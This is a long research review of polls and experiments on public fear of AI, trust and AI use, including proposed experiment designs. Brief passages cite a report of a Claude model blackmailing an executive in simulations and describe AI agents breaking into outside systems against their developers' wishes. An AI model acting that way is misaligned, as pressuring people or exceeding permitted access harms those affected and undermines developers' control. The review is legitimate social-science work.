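It isn't clear why people in some countries are so worried about AI. Wealth alone can't explain it, because in wealthy Singapore, 46% of people use AI daily, the highest share in the survey, and 77% of those who have heard of AI expect it to help their country. Diego-Rosell suggests in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that people who already feel a lot of stress or worry may bring those feelings to questions about AI. Gallup can't separate those feelings from reactions to AI itself in its data.

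The relationship between attitudes toward AI and its use across countries also depends on whom researchers survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Trust in AI was also higher in those five countries, so Gallup's paradox did not appear among these workers. However, the survey was online and probably overrepresented urban and educated people in poorer countries.

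### What frequent use does to worry

Gallup also found that frequent users trust AI more. In the United States, 45% of daily users strongly trusted it to give accurate information, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who used it less often and 8% of those who had never used it. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the biggest open question is whether using AI reassures people or people who already trust it are more willing to use it.

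NORC interprets very similar data less cautiously, suggesting that trust and use reinforce each other and that familiarity appears to build confidence. This may be true, but a single survey can't show it. In NORC's survey, people with more education and higher incomes trusted AI more, and more educated people also used it more, so education could account for part of the link between trust and use.

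Trends over several years are a little more informative. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table compares it with the share who told Pew they use ChatGPT. In 2026, Pew changed the question about use.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Use ChatGPT |
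|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not available |
| 2022 | 38% | Not available |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when few of them had tried ChatGPT, then barely changed while use more than doubled. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports the same timing in 32 countries, where attitudes changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and have shifted little since. Excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, often in the same people.

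Even a fairly strong calming effect from using AI would be hard to see in national figures, so the flat trend doesn't rule one out. In NORC's survey, about 48% of users expected AI to make society worse, compared with 65% of never-users, a gap of 17 points. Even if using AI caused the whole gap, an extra 26 users per 100 people, the increase in ChatGPT use since 2023, would lower national pessimism by only about 4 points (0.26 × 17), which a year of alarming news could easily offset.

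Not all the trends look flat. In Gallup's research with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. The rise came as more people said they were knowledgeable about AI, which counts against the idea that familiarity always reassures people. But these totals have the same limitation as the others, since the people who learned more about AI may not be the ones whose opinion of it worsened.

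### Young adults

Americans under 30 are among the heaviest users of AI and, in most of these polls, the most wary of it. In NORC's November 2025 survey, 73% of them used AI in their personal lives, a share no other age group exceeded, and 58% used it at work, virtually tied for the highest. In Pew's February survey, 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In Gallup's research with Bentley University, the share of them who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase in any age group.

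Young people's worry might come from experience with the tools, or from starting a career just as employers adopt AI. In the Bentley-Gallup research, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

Comparing age groups can mislead, just as comparing countries can. Young adults could be the most wary group and the heaviest users even if the most wary young adults avoid AI. If 48% of young adults expect harm and 73% use AI, as few as 21% could do both, or 44% of those who expect harm. The 48% and 73% figures also come from different polls.

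The polls differ on which age group is most negative about AI. In NORC's survey, 52% of under-30s expected AI to make society worse, compared with 54% of all adults. The age group that became more negative between August and November 2025 was 30 to 44, which was also the only one whose personal use of AI fell, from 70% to 65%.

That would be expected if worry lowered use, but each survey included perhaps 250 to 300 people of that age, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point drop. Even a real drop would not show whether views or use changed first.

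## Experiments that raised fear of AI or gave people AI to use

The surveys above can't show whether fear changes use, because frightened people may differ from calm ones in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads something frightening, so the groups start out alike on average.

Several experiments have raised people's fear of AI, but apparently none has raised fear of losing control of AI and then recorded whether people used AI.

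### Reading warnings of an AI catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans without a background in computer science for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of articles and kept the answers of the 815 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

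One set, which 97 of these people read, warned of catastrophe. It contained excerpts from three publications:

- a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, including AI systems that drift from their goals and seek power
- a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who left Google and warned of the technology's dangers
- an Anthropic report on simulations in which a Claude model blackmailed an executive

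The other four groups read neutral articles about large language models or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. The researchers mainly wanted to test whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. They included the warnings to check that a single reading session could change views at all.

They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

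Bayes factor = probability of the results if views changed / probability of the results if they did not

A Bayes factor of 10 means the results are ten times as likely if the warnings changed people's views as if they didn't. A factor of 1/10 means the reverse, and researchers usually write it as 10 in favor of no change. Hou and colleagues call a factor below 3 in either direction inconclusive and one above 10 strong evidence. Unlike p-values, Bayes factors help distinguish evidence of no effect from a study too small to find one.

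The table gives the main results for the 97 people who read the warnings. The last column shows the probability of a change after the data, assuming a 50% chance before the data.

| Outcome | Average change | Bayes factor | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | 147,324 for a change | Over 99.99% |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | 36.87 for a change | 97% |
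| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | 1.47 for no change | 40% |
| AI will replace human workers (combined score) | 0.00 | 7.01 for no change | 12% |

The first three changes are in points on five-point scales, and the last is in the share of answers that favor AI. These Bayes factors also depend on how large a change the researchers thought plausible. For the five-point scales, they assumed changes would be spread around zero with a standard deviation of half a point.

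Two of the six questions in the combined score on replacing workers came closest to measuring intention to use AI. They asked whether, in 10 to 20 years, people would rather have AI manage their medical treatment and teach children. After the warnings, the share choosing AI fell by 6 percentage points for medical treatment and 4 points for teaching, while the share expecting AI to put human experts out of work rose by 9 points. These changes canceled out in the combined score, so the evidence that the score didn't change doesn't show that people's preferences stayed the same.

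The preference questions alone gave inconclusive results, with Bayes factors of 1.25 and 1.41 in favor of no change. The 4-point fall for teaching amounts to about three people. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether people intended to use today's AI tools, and did not record whether they used any after the reading.

### Why concern about losing control seemed to fall

People reported slightly less concern about losing control of AI after reading that it might seize power, probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after. Beforehand, people rated statements that are easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterward, they rated more extreme ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement would probably have fallen even if nobody had read anything.

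Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same questions in the same order. The published averages give these changes:

| What people read | People | Concern about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | Positive view of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Articles on language models | 337 | −0.35 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
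| Articles on recommendation systems | 381 | −0.72 | +0.14 | +0.08 |

Concern about losing control fell least among people who read the warnings. It fell about 0.6 points less than in the recommendation group and about 0.2 points less than in the language-model group. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.2 for each gap, so the first gap is clear, but the range for the second only just excludes zero. The second gap may be smaller because the articles on language models also said that nobody fully understands how these systems work, which is close to one of the later statements about control.

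The warnings probably raised fear of losing control, although the before-and-after comparison was inconclusive. The same comparison also strengthens the result on safety testing, where the questions changed too.

The main part of the experiment bears on Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that words such as "autonomous" mislead people into fearing AI. Hou and colleagues edited the neutral articles to describe AI to some readers as thinking and acting by itself, and to others as a tool. This made no clear difference to concern about losing control, with a Bayes factor of 7.14 for no effect. For the articles on language models alone, the factor was only 1.94, which is inconclusive. One session is also little exposure compared with the years people have spent reading this kind of language.

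### Headlines about catastrophe and present harms

Some critics argue that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans.

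The researchers randomly assigned people to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions. The headlines described AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a 10-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the increase was only 0.31 points, which was not significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. These effects are small, since 0.28 points is 7% of the five-point scale's range.

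Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points. In the second, however, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would have less impact if they happened, by 0.42 points on a 10-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

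In all groups, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about the two kinds of risk formed separate factors. Researchers can therefore raise one fear about AI without lowering another, which helps in designing an experiment about fear of losing control of AI. However, "catastrophe" also includes risks other than AI escaping control.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, but they did not measure whether people used AI or intended to use it. One outcome was a behavior, signing a petition for responsible AI development, but a person can sign that petition and still use AI tools.

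### Social media for AI agents

The 2026 experiment in *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* focused on a more specific fear. It took place shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social media platform where AI agents post and reply to each other without direct human involvement. The researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either such platforms or AI applications designed around people.

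People who read about the platforms saw AI as more of an existential threat. The researchers report that this effect came largely from heavy users of AI tools, and that general anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern.

If this is right, people who use AI heavily can still be alarmed by news about it. They may understand better what agents could do together, or may just find agents easier to imagine. For example, someone who has given an agent access to their email might picture it sharing what it reads, rather than the harmless chat room that a person who has only heard of agents might picture.

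But 170 people are too few to give much confidence that the article affected heavy and light users differently. With 85 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. If half the participants were heavy users, the effects on heavy and light users would have to differ by about 0.86 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. A true difference that large would be surprising after one short article.

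The researchers grouped people by their AI use but did not treat it as an outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alarmed heavy users cut back.

### Fearful and hopeful messages

In the Oxford master's dissertation *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles about existential risk from AI or to a control group. All three explained that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the risks, one on promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

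The fearful article raised perceptions of risk most. After reading it, 9% of people rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no significant differences between them.

Johanna measured intentions to read more about AI risks and to discuss them with others in the next six months. Both the hopeful and the fearful article slightly strengthened these intentions. This fits the idea that people respond to fear of uncontrollable AI through politics and conversation, but Johanna did not measure whether participants planned to use AI tools less, so the experiment cannot show that they would respond only in those ways.

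The study used only one article of each kind, so details other than emotional tone could explain the differences. For example, readers found the fearful article less credible. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### Losing control of government decisions

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to raising fear of lost control. The researchers showed 1,198 UK adults three short scenarios about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In each, they randomly varied whether officials or AI did the work and how they described the AI. Some descriptions mentioned only the AI's benefits. Others added that the government could become dependent on AI, that people could not properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

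Participants then rated how far they felt that people were losing control, from 1 to 7:

| Scenario | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | About 4.5 |
| AI that creates dependence | 5.43 |
| AI whose decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI whose workings are opaque | 5.43 |

Even the favorable description of AI made people feel less in control, but it also raised their trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. People can therefore welcome what AI does for them and still feel that it gives them less control.

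After reading about the risks, between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI. This is a preference about policy, as nobody asked them whether they would use AI themselves. Their answers may also be partly a reaction to the scenarios. Someone who has just read about a government that cannot function without AI might want less AI than in that scenario but more than the government uses today.

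The two statements were also about a different kind of control. One was that people are losing control over important government decisions, and the other was that anonymous forces make decisions that affect one's life. A person could agree with both because of AI systems that do exactly what officials want.

### Giving people ChatGPT to use

Researchers can also give people AI and then measure their fear. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, but only 30% used it at least weekly and 23% never used it.

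The researchers randomly split 1,041 people into two groups. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. Everyone then answered questions about their jobs, AI and government policy.

Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. They found neither:

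| Outcome | Effect of encouragement to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Expecting to lose one's job to technology | No significant change |
| Expecting to lose one's job to someone better with technology | No significant change |
| Seeing AI as beneficial to oneself or in general | 5 to 8 percentage points more likely |
| Seeing AI as a serious threat to humanity, or wanting government limits on it | 7 to 10 percentage points less likely |

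This is the best evidence so far that using AI can reduce fear of it because, unlike in everyday life, people who already liked AI could not choose to be in the group that used it. Frequent and infrequent users may therefore differ in trust and worry in the opinion polls partly because using AI reassures people.

With ChatGPT, people became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, but their fear of losing their own job did not change, which is another reason not to combine the two fears into one score. The average result for jobs may hide a difference between women and men, though. Among women, the share expecting to lose their job to someone better with technology was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. Among men, it was 8% without ChatGPT and 10% with it.

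The reassurance may not last or apply to newer AI. People answered immediately after using a text tool for harmless tasks, and a pleasant half hour with a chatbot is little evidence of whether more capable systems will stay under control. AI agents that can send messages and spend money might alarm people instead. The question about a threat to humanity covers misuse as well as loss of control.

The study provides no evidence on whether fear reduces use, because the researchers varied use itself. They did not measure intention to use AI or how much people used it afterward.

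### Experiments that measured acceptance or use

Researchers have already measured the missing outcomes in experiments about other worries. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), which studied threats to people's sense of themselves, describes two experiments in which people imagined getting help with work such as preparing a presentation. The researchers randomly varied whether the help came from ChatGPT or a colleague, and whether the person had asked for it. They then measured how willing people were to accept the help and how likely they were to use the technology again, which are intentions rather than behavior.

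The experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) recorded how often participants followed an AI system's recommendations when answering questions about images. The control group followed them 44% of the time. Participants who were given a reason to worry about their own image followed them 4.5 percentage points less often and got more answers wrong as a result. A worry unrelated to AI's quality can therefore reduce its use even when people are paid for correct answers.

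### A decisive experiment

An experiment on fear of lost control could combine these methods. It would need to account for the fact that a story about AI escaping control also makes AI look capable. Someone who reads that an AI agent broke into a company's database might become more afraid of it but also more eager to try it on a spreadsheet, and the two effects on willingness to use AI could cancel out.

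Researchers could address this by randomly assigning people to one of three accounts of equally capable AI agents:

- **Lost control:** the agents break into outside systems against their developers' wishes.
- **Control maintained:** the agents find the same security flaws, but only where their developers asked them to look.
- **Job replacement:** the agents do their work as instructed and replace a team of security analysts.

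The first two groups would have read about equally impressive AI, so comparing them would show the effect of fear of losing control of AI. Comparing the first and third would show whether fear of job loss has a different effect.

Participants would then do paid tasks with an optional AI assistant, and the researchers would log when they used it. Some tasks, such as drafting a letter, would need only a chatbot. Others would offer an agent that could act for participants, for example by spending part of their bonus, because fear of losing control may matter more there.

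People who have just read a frightening article might avoid AI because they think the researchers want them to. Presenting the reading and the tasks as separate studies would reduce this problem, but the researchers would have to explain the connection afterward. They would also have to ask participants about AI tools they had open in another window, because the logs would not record them.

The effect in the image experiment gives a rough idea of the sample needed. Suppose 44% of people in one group use the assistant for a task and fear lowers this to 39.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, the number of people in each group is

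7.85 × [0.44 × 0.56 + 0.395 × 0.605] / 0.045² ≈ 1,880

or about 5,600 for all three groups. Giving each person several tasks would reduce this number. With ten tasks, and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's choices on different tasks, about 700 people per group would be enough.

An article's effect on use depends largely on how much it frightens readers. If each standard deviation of fear lowers use by 0.1 standard deviations, close to the weak correlation that Coelho and colleagues found, an article that raised fear by 0.3 standard deviations would lower use by about 1.5 points. One that raised fear by 0.9 standard deviations, about as much as the scenarios of Wuttke and colleagues raised the feeling of lost control, would lower use by about 4.5 points.

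Showing that fear has no effect could take even more people. The table gives the number needed per group if each person makes one choice. The Bayes factors assume that plausible effects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and that the two groups turn out to use AI equally often.

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point fall | 1,880 |
| 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point fall | 17,100 |
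| Bayes factor of 3 for no effect | 1,950 |
| Bayes factor of 10 for no effect | 24,100 |

Using stronger material would therefore help more than recruiting a larger sample. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia read stories about AI risks. All the stories raised concern, but those about individual victims raised it more than those based on statistics. An account of the 2026 break-ins could follow one engineer at a company that an AI agent attacked.

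The effect of even a frightening story may fade within days, but people who fear uncontrollable AI in everyday life may have felt that way for years. Researchers could send participants a new story every week for two months and, with their permission, log their use of AI at home and at work. They should also record how much participants used AI beforehand, since heavy users may be the most easily alarmed and have the most room to cut back.

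## People who accept AI only with a human in charge

Fear of losing control of AI might change the conditions under which people accept it without changing how much they use it. Researchers can learn little about those conditions from polls showing that people want governments to keep AI under human control, because a voter can want strict rules for AI companies and still be happy for software to approve a loan. They learn more by describing a particular decision and asking people who should make it.

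### Seven decisions, before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, did this in Switzerland on either side of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, asking about seven decisions that AI could make. People rated how acceptable AI would be for each, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable), and chose the best way to make the decision. Here are their choices, averaged over all seven:

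| Best way to make the decision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Conditional acceptance was still the most common view in 2023, but support for the two options that combine AI with a human had fallen from 72% to 67%. More people wanted to keep AI out altogether, although Baumann and colleagues describe the change as a greater demand for human oversight.

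The ratings also fell slightly. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share of "definitely acceptable" answers fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Based on these figures, the average rating dropped from about 2.77 to 2.60, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

The paper gives both four and five as the number of decisions for which acceptance fell significantly. The preference for human control rose significantly for five decisions. In this table, the scale for human control runs from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), and the acceptance ratings are simple averages of the scores for men and women.

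| Decision | Change between 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|
| Identifying fake news on a social network | More people found AI completely unacceptable |
| Setting an insurance premium from past claims | Human control rose from 2.33 to 2.58 |
| Granting a loan based on credit history | Human control rose from 2.55 to 2.81 |
| Diagnosing a patient from medical data | Acceptance fell from about 2.76 to 2.56 |
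| Choosing job applicants to interview from their CVs | AI deciding under oversight rose from 17.67% to 20.12% |
| Ending a patient's therapy | Acceptance fell from about 2.17 to 1.95 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Fewer people wanted a human to decide with advice from AI |

For all seven decisions, fewer people called AI definitely acceptable. Support for letting AI decide under human oversight fell for every decision except hiring. Support for human decisions with AI advice fell for diagnosis, hiring, therapy and prisoner release, and by 2023 about 40% of people wanted humans to make these decisions alone.

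The exception for hiring may be due to chance. Even if both surveys were simple random samples, a rise from 17.67% to 20.12% would have a p-value of about 0.09, and the weighting makes the estimate less certain. Hiring also stood out in the United States, where Gallup (2026) found that the share of respondents who thought AI was worse than people at recommending whom to hire had barely changed. Gallup asked a different question in a different country, so its finding does little to explain the Swiss result.

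The preference for human control rose by about 0.25 points each for insurance and loans, compared with an average of about 0.14 across all seven decisions. This would be surprising if people were mainly reacting to the most dangerous uses of AI. However, answers about therapy and prisoners were already closer to the top of the scale, so they had less room to rise.

### Different people in each survey

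The two surveys appear to have had different participants, since people answered anonymously and the researchers compared the results as two independent samples. The surveys can therefore show that opinion in Switzerland shifted, but not how many people changed their minds. The 7.5-point rise in support for humans deciding alone could mean that 7.5 people in every 100 adopted that view, or that 20 adopted it while 12.5 abandoned it.

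The surveys also can't show that ChatGPT caused the shift, because other things changed in those 17 months, including how much the Swiss media wrote about AI. By the second survey, 45% of participants had tried ChatGPT. The researchers' main analysis of who accepts AI did not include ChatGPT use, so it can't show whether trying ChatGPT made people more or less accepting. In the British experiment described above, using ChatGPT improved people's views of AI.

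Between 2022 and 2023, the share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide whether to end a therapy rose from 30% to 56%, while the share of German speakers rose from 28% to 32%. Both groups could use the same ChatGPT, so the tool alone can't easily explain why the share rose so much more among French speakers. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the media in the two regions may have covered AI differently.

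The survey was also designed to leave out fear of uncontrollable AI. In its introduction, participants were told to think about AI systems in use today and their obvious further developments, and not about "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. If they followed this instruction, the growing preference for human decisions had little to do with fear of AI escaping control.

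The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have imagined more autonomous AI anyway. Calling such systems unrealistic may also have discouraged people from expressing their fear of them. The second survey took place three years before the break-ins of 2026, so it doesn't cover people's reactions to them.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. Each result compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human doing the same task:

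d = (average acceptance of AI − average acceptance of a human) / standard deviation

The overall d was −0.15, a slight preference for humans. A randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 46% of the time.

The title refers to two ways of seeing AI, as a tool that people use or as an agent that makes decisions with some independence. Coders recorded features of the AI in each study, and Li and colleagues then linked those features to one view or the other. The meta-analysis did not measure how participants saw the AI. The feature most closely related to control is whether the AI only gave advice or did the task itself with little or no human intervention.

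The table shows how much d changed with each feature when the others stayed the same:

| Feature | Change in d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is more capable than humans at the task | +0.475 | < 0.001 |
| The AI acts instead of advising | −0.335 | < 0.001 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.228 | 0.018 |
| The task involves moral judgment | −0.204 | 0.021 |
| The user is closely involved in the process | +0.048 | 0.596 |

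The paper describes the second result as advisory AI being 9.36% more likely to be accepted, which is misleading. The figure means that a randomly chosen rating of AI that advises has about a 59% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI that acts, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Fear of losing control and fear of errors that nobody is there to catch would both make people less willing to accept AI that acts by itself. But greater capability raised acceptance, which fits fear of errors better, because people who fear that AI will escape control should find a more capable system more alarming. According to the model, AI that acts by itself but outperforms humans is slightly more acceptable than an ordinary AI adviser (0.475 − 0.335 = +0.14). This is tentative, because only 21 of the 287 results involved AI that was more capable than humans.

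Involving users made no clear difference, perhaps because "involvement" included chores such as entering data and adjusting settings, which is not the same as having a doctor or judge in charge. Li and colleagues also expected involvement to make a tool less convenient but an agent more reassuring, and these opposite effects could have canceled out.

In the meta-analysis, acceptance was higher in more recent publications, by about 0.02 per year, whereas it fell in Switzerland. These findings are compatible because the trend would add only about 0.03 over the 17 months between the Swiss surveys, and a burst of bad news could easily outweigh that. The meta-analysis also measured acceptance of AI relative to humans, while the Swiss ratings had no such comparison.

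Many people are willing to let AI do part of their work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), US workers were positive about AI agents automating 46.1% of the tasks they were asked about, even after considering job loss and whether they would enjoy their work less. The most common reason they gave was that it would free up time for more valuable work.

### Patients who want a doctor to check

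Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 Australians recruited through Prolific and social media. Participants were not typical of the country, as 71% had a university degree and about half used AI outside healthcare at least daily.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI health tools are confusing or difficult to use | 12.7% |
| I feel anxious about relying on AI for decisions about my health | 49.8% |
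| I worry that AI errors may put my health at risk | 62.9% |
| I am likely to consent to AI-generated medical summaries | 64.4% |
| I would be more comfortable if my doctor reviewed the summaries first | 88.0% |
| Clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI's output | 90.9% |

Half of these Australians were anxious about relying on AI, but only about one in eight found the tools confusing. Many more worried about the consequences of an error. This doesn't fit well with Venkatesh's model, in which anxiety discourages people from using a technology by making it seem hard to use.

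The totals also show that wanting a doctor to review AI's work is not a reliable sign of anxiety. Since 88.0% of participants would be more comfortable with a review and 49.8% were anxious, at least 76% of the anxious participants must have wanted one, as must at least 76% of those who did not say they were anxious.

Participants also compared two summaries of a medical consultation without knowing that GPT-4 had written one and a doctor the other. Most (70.9%) said they would prefer the AI's summary. When asked which one AI had written, 53.8% chose correctly, which is no better than guessing given the sample size. So people who want a doctor in charge may still like what AI produces. But participants compared only one pair of summaries, and the doctor's misspelled the name of the patient's granddaughter.

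Larger and more clinical samples also favor supervised AI:

- In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, patients' average comfort with AI in diagnosis was 3.90 if a physician supervised it and 1.64 if not. If the two disagreed, 66.8% wanted to follow the physician and 2.6% the AI.
- *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies that compared care by physicians, by AI and by both. Most patients preferred physicians who use AI as support.
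- *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Although only 57.6% had a positive view of AI in healthcare, 71.4% preferred facilities that use it.

A patient may therefore avoid a hospital that has no AI and also refuse to let AI make a diagnosis alone.

### Is it fear of losing control?

People might want a human in charge because they fear that AI will escape control. They might also expect AI to make mistakes, treat some groups unfairly or leave nobody to blame when something goes wrong. Any of these reasons could lead someone in the Swiss survey to choose "a human decides alone".

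Researchers can test for fear of errors by telling people that AI and humans are equally accurate. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered people a free stress diagnosis. Both groups read the same information about accuracy, but 40% signed up when a human would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would.

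The gap of 14 percentage points suggests that accuracy isn't people's only concern. They may prefer talking to a person, or doubt that a computer's average accuracy applies to them. Fear of losing control is not a plausible explanation, because a program that assesses stress has little opportunity to escape anyone's control.

In the cancer review, though, a minority of patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it diagnosed more accurately than physicians.

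Other people want AI to reach its decisions in a particular way. In *Position* (2026), over 25% of participants considered it essential for AI to decide much as they would if they had enough time and information. A larger share, 86.6%, could imagine preferring AI that reasons like a human over equally accurate alternatives, but this is weaker evidence because a person needs to think of only one such situation to agree. These preferences could reflect a wish for control, but they concern understanding AI's decisions more than being able to stop it.

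The British experiment on government decisions provides the best evidence that control matters separately from performance, because even a purely favorable description of AI made people feel less in control. Wuttke and colleagues report that 45.4% of participants felt a lack of control when officials did the work, compared with 81.6% after reading that the government could become dependent on AI. However, these answers are about citizens' influence over government, not AI escaping control.

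Some people may object on principle to AI acting without human control, whatever the risks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures this with statements such as "machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control". It notes that measuring objections that depend on results would require other questions, which vary how well the weapons perform or how many civilians they harm. The same distinction applies to medicine, where a patient who objects on principle will still want a doctor after learning that AI makes fewer mistakes, but so will a patient who fears losing control of AI.

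### A question that would separate the reasons

Researchers could ask people to choose between safeguards that address different concerns. For example, a survey could ask, "A hospital plans to use an AI system that diagnoses patients as accurately as its best doctors. It can add only one safeguard. Which should it choose?"

| Safeguard | Concern it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| A doctor checks every diagnosis | Errors |
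| Independent auditors test whether the AI treats all groups of patients equally | Fairness |
| A named doctor is legally responsible for every diagnosis | Responsibility |
| The AI cannot act outside its assigned task, and staff can always shut it down | Loss of control |

The answers would still be ambiguous, because someone worried about errors might also like to be able to shut the system down. Randomly varying the AI's accuracy would help. As accuracy improves, people who mainly fear errors should care less about safeguards, while people who fear losing control should want the shutdown option just as much, or more if greater accuracy makes the AI seem more powerful. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) varied accuracy this way in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, telling some of their 2,675 respondents that the AI was proven more accurate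 than human doctors.

The survey would also need a separate question about whether people expect AI to act against human direction. If fear of losing control changes the terms on which people accept AI, people who fear this more should choose the shutdown option more often than others who are equally worried about errors.

Survey respondents don't have to wait or pay for the safeguards they request, so they may request more than they would choose in practice. Researchers could test this by offering patients a real choice between an AI-written explanation of their test results now and a doctor-checked one in two days. Some of the 88.0% who would be more comfortable with a doctor's review might decide not to wait. To study fear of losing control, researchers could let people choose between an AI agent that works quickly by itself and one that asks for permission before each step.
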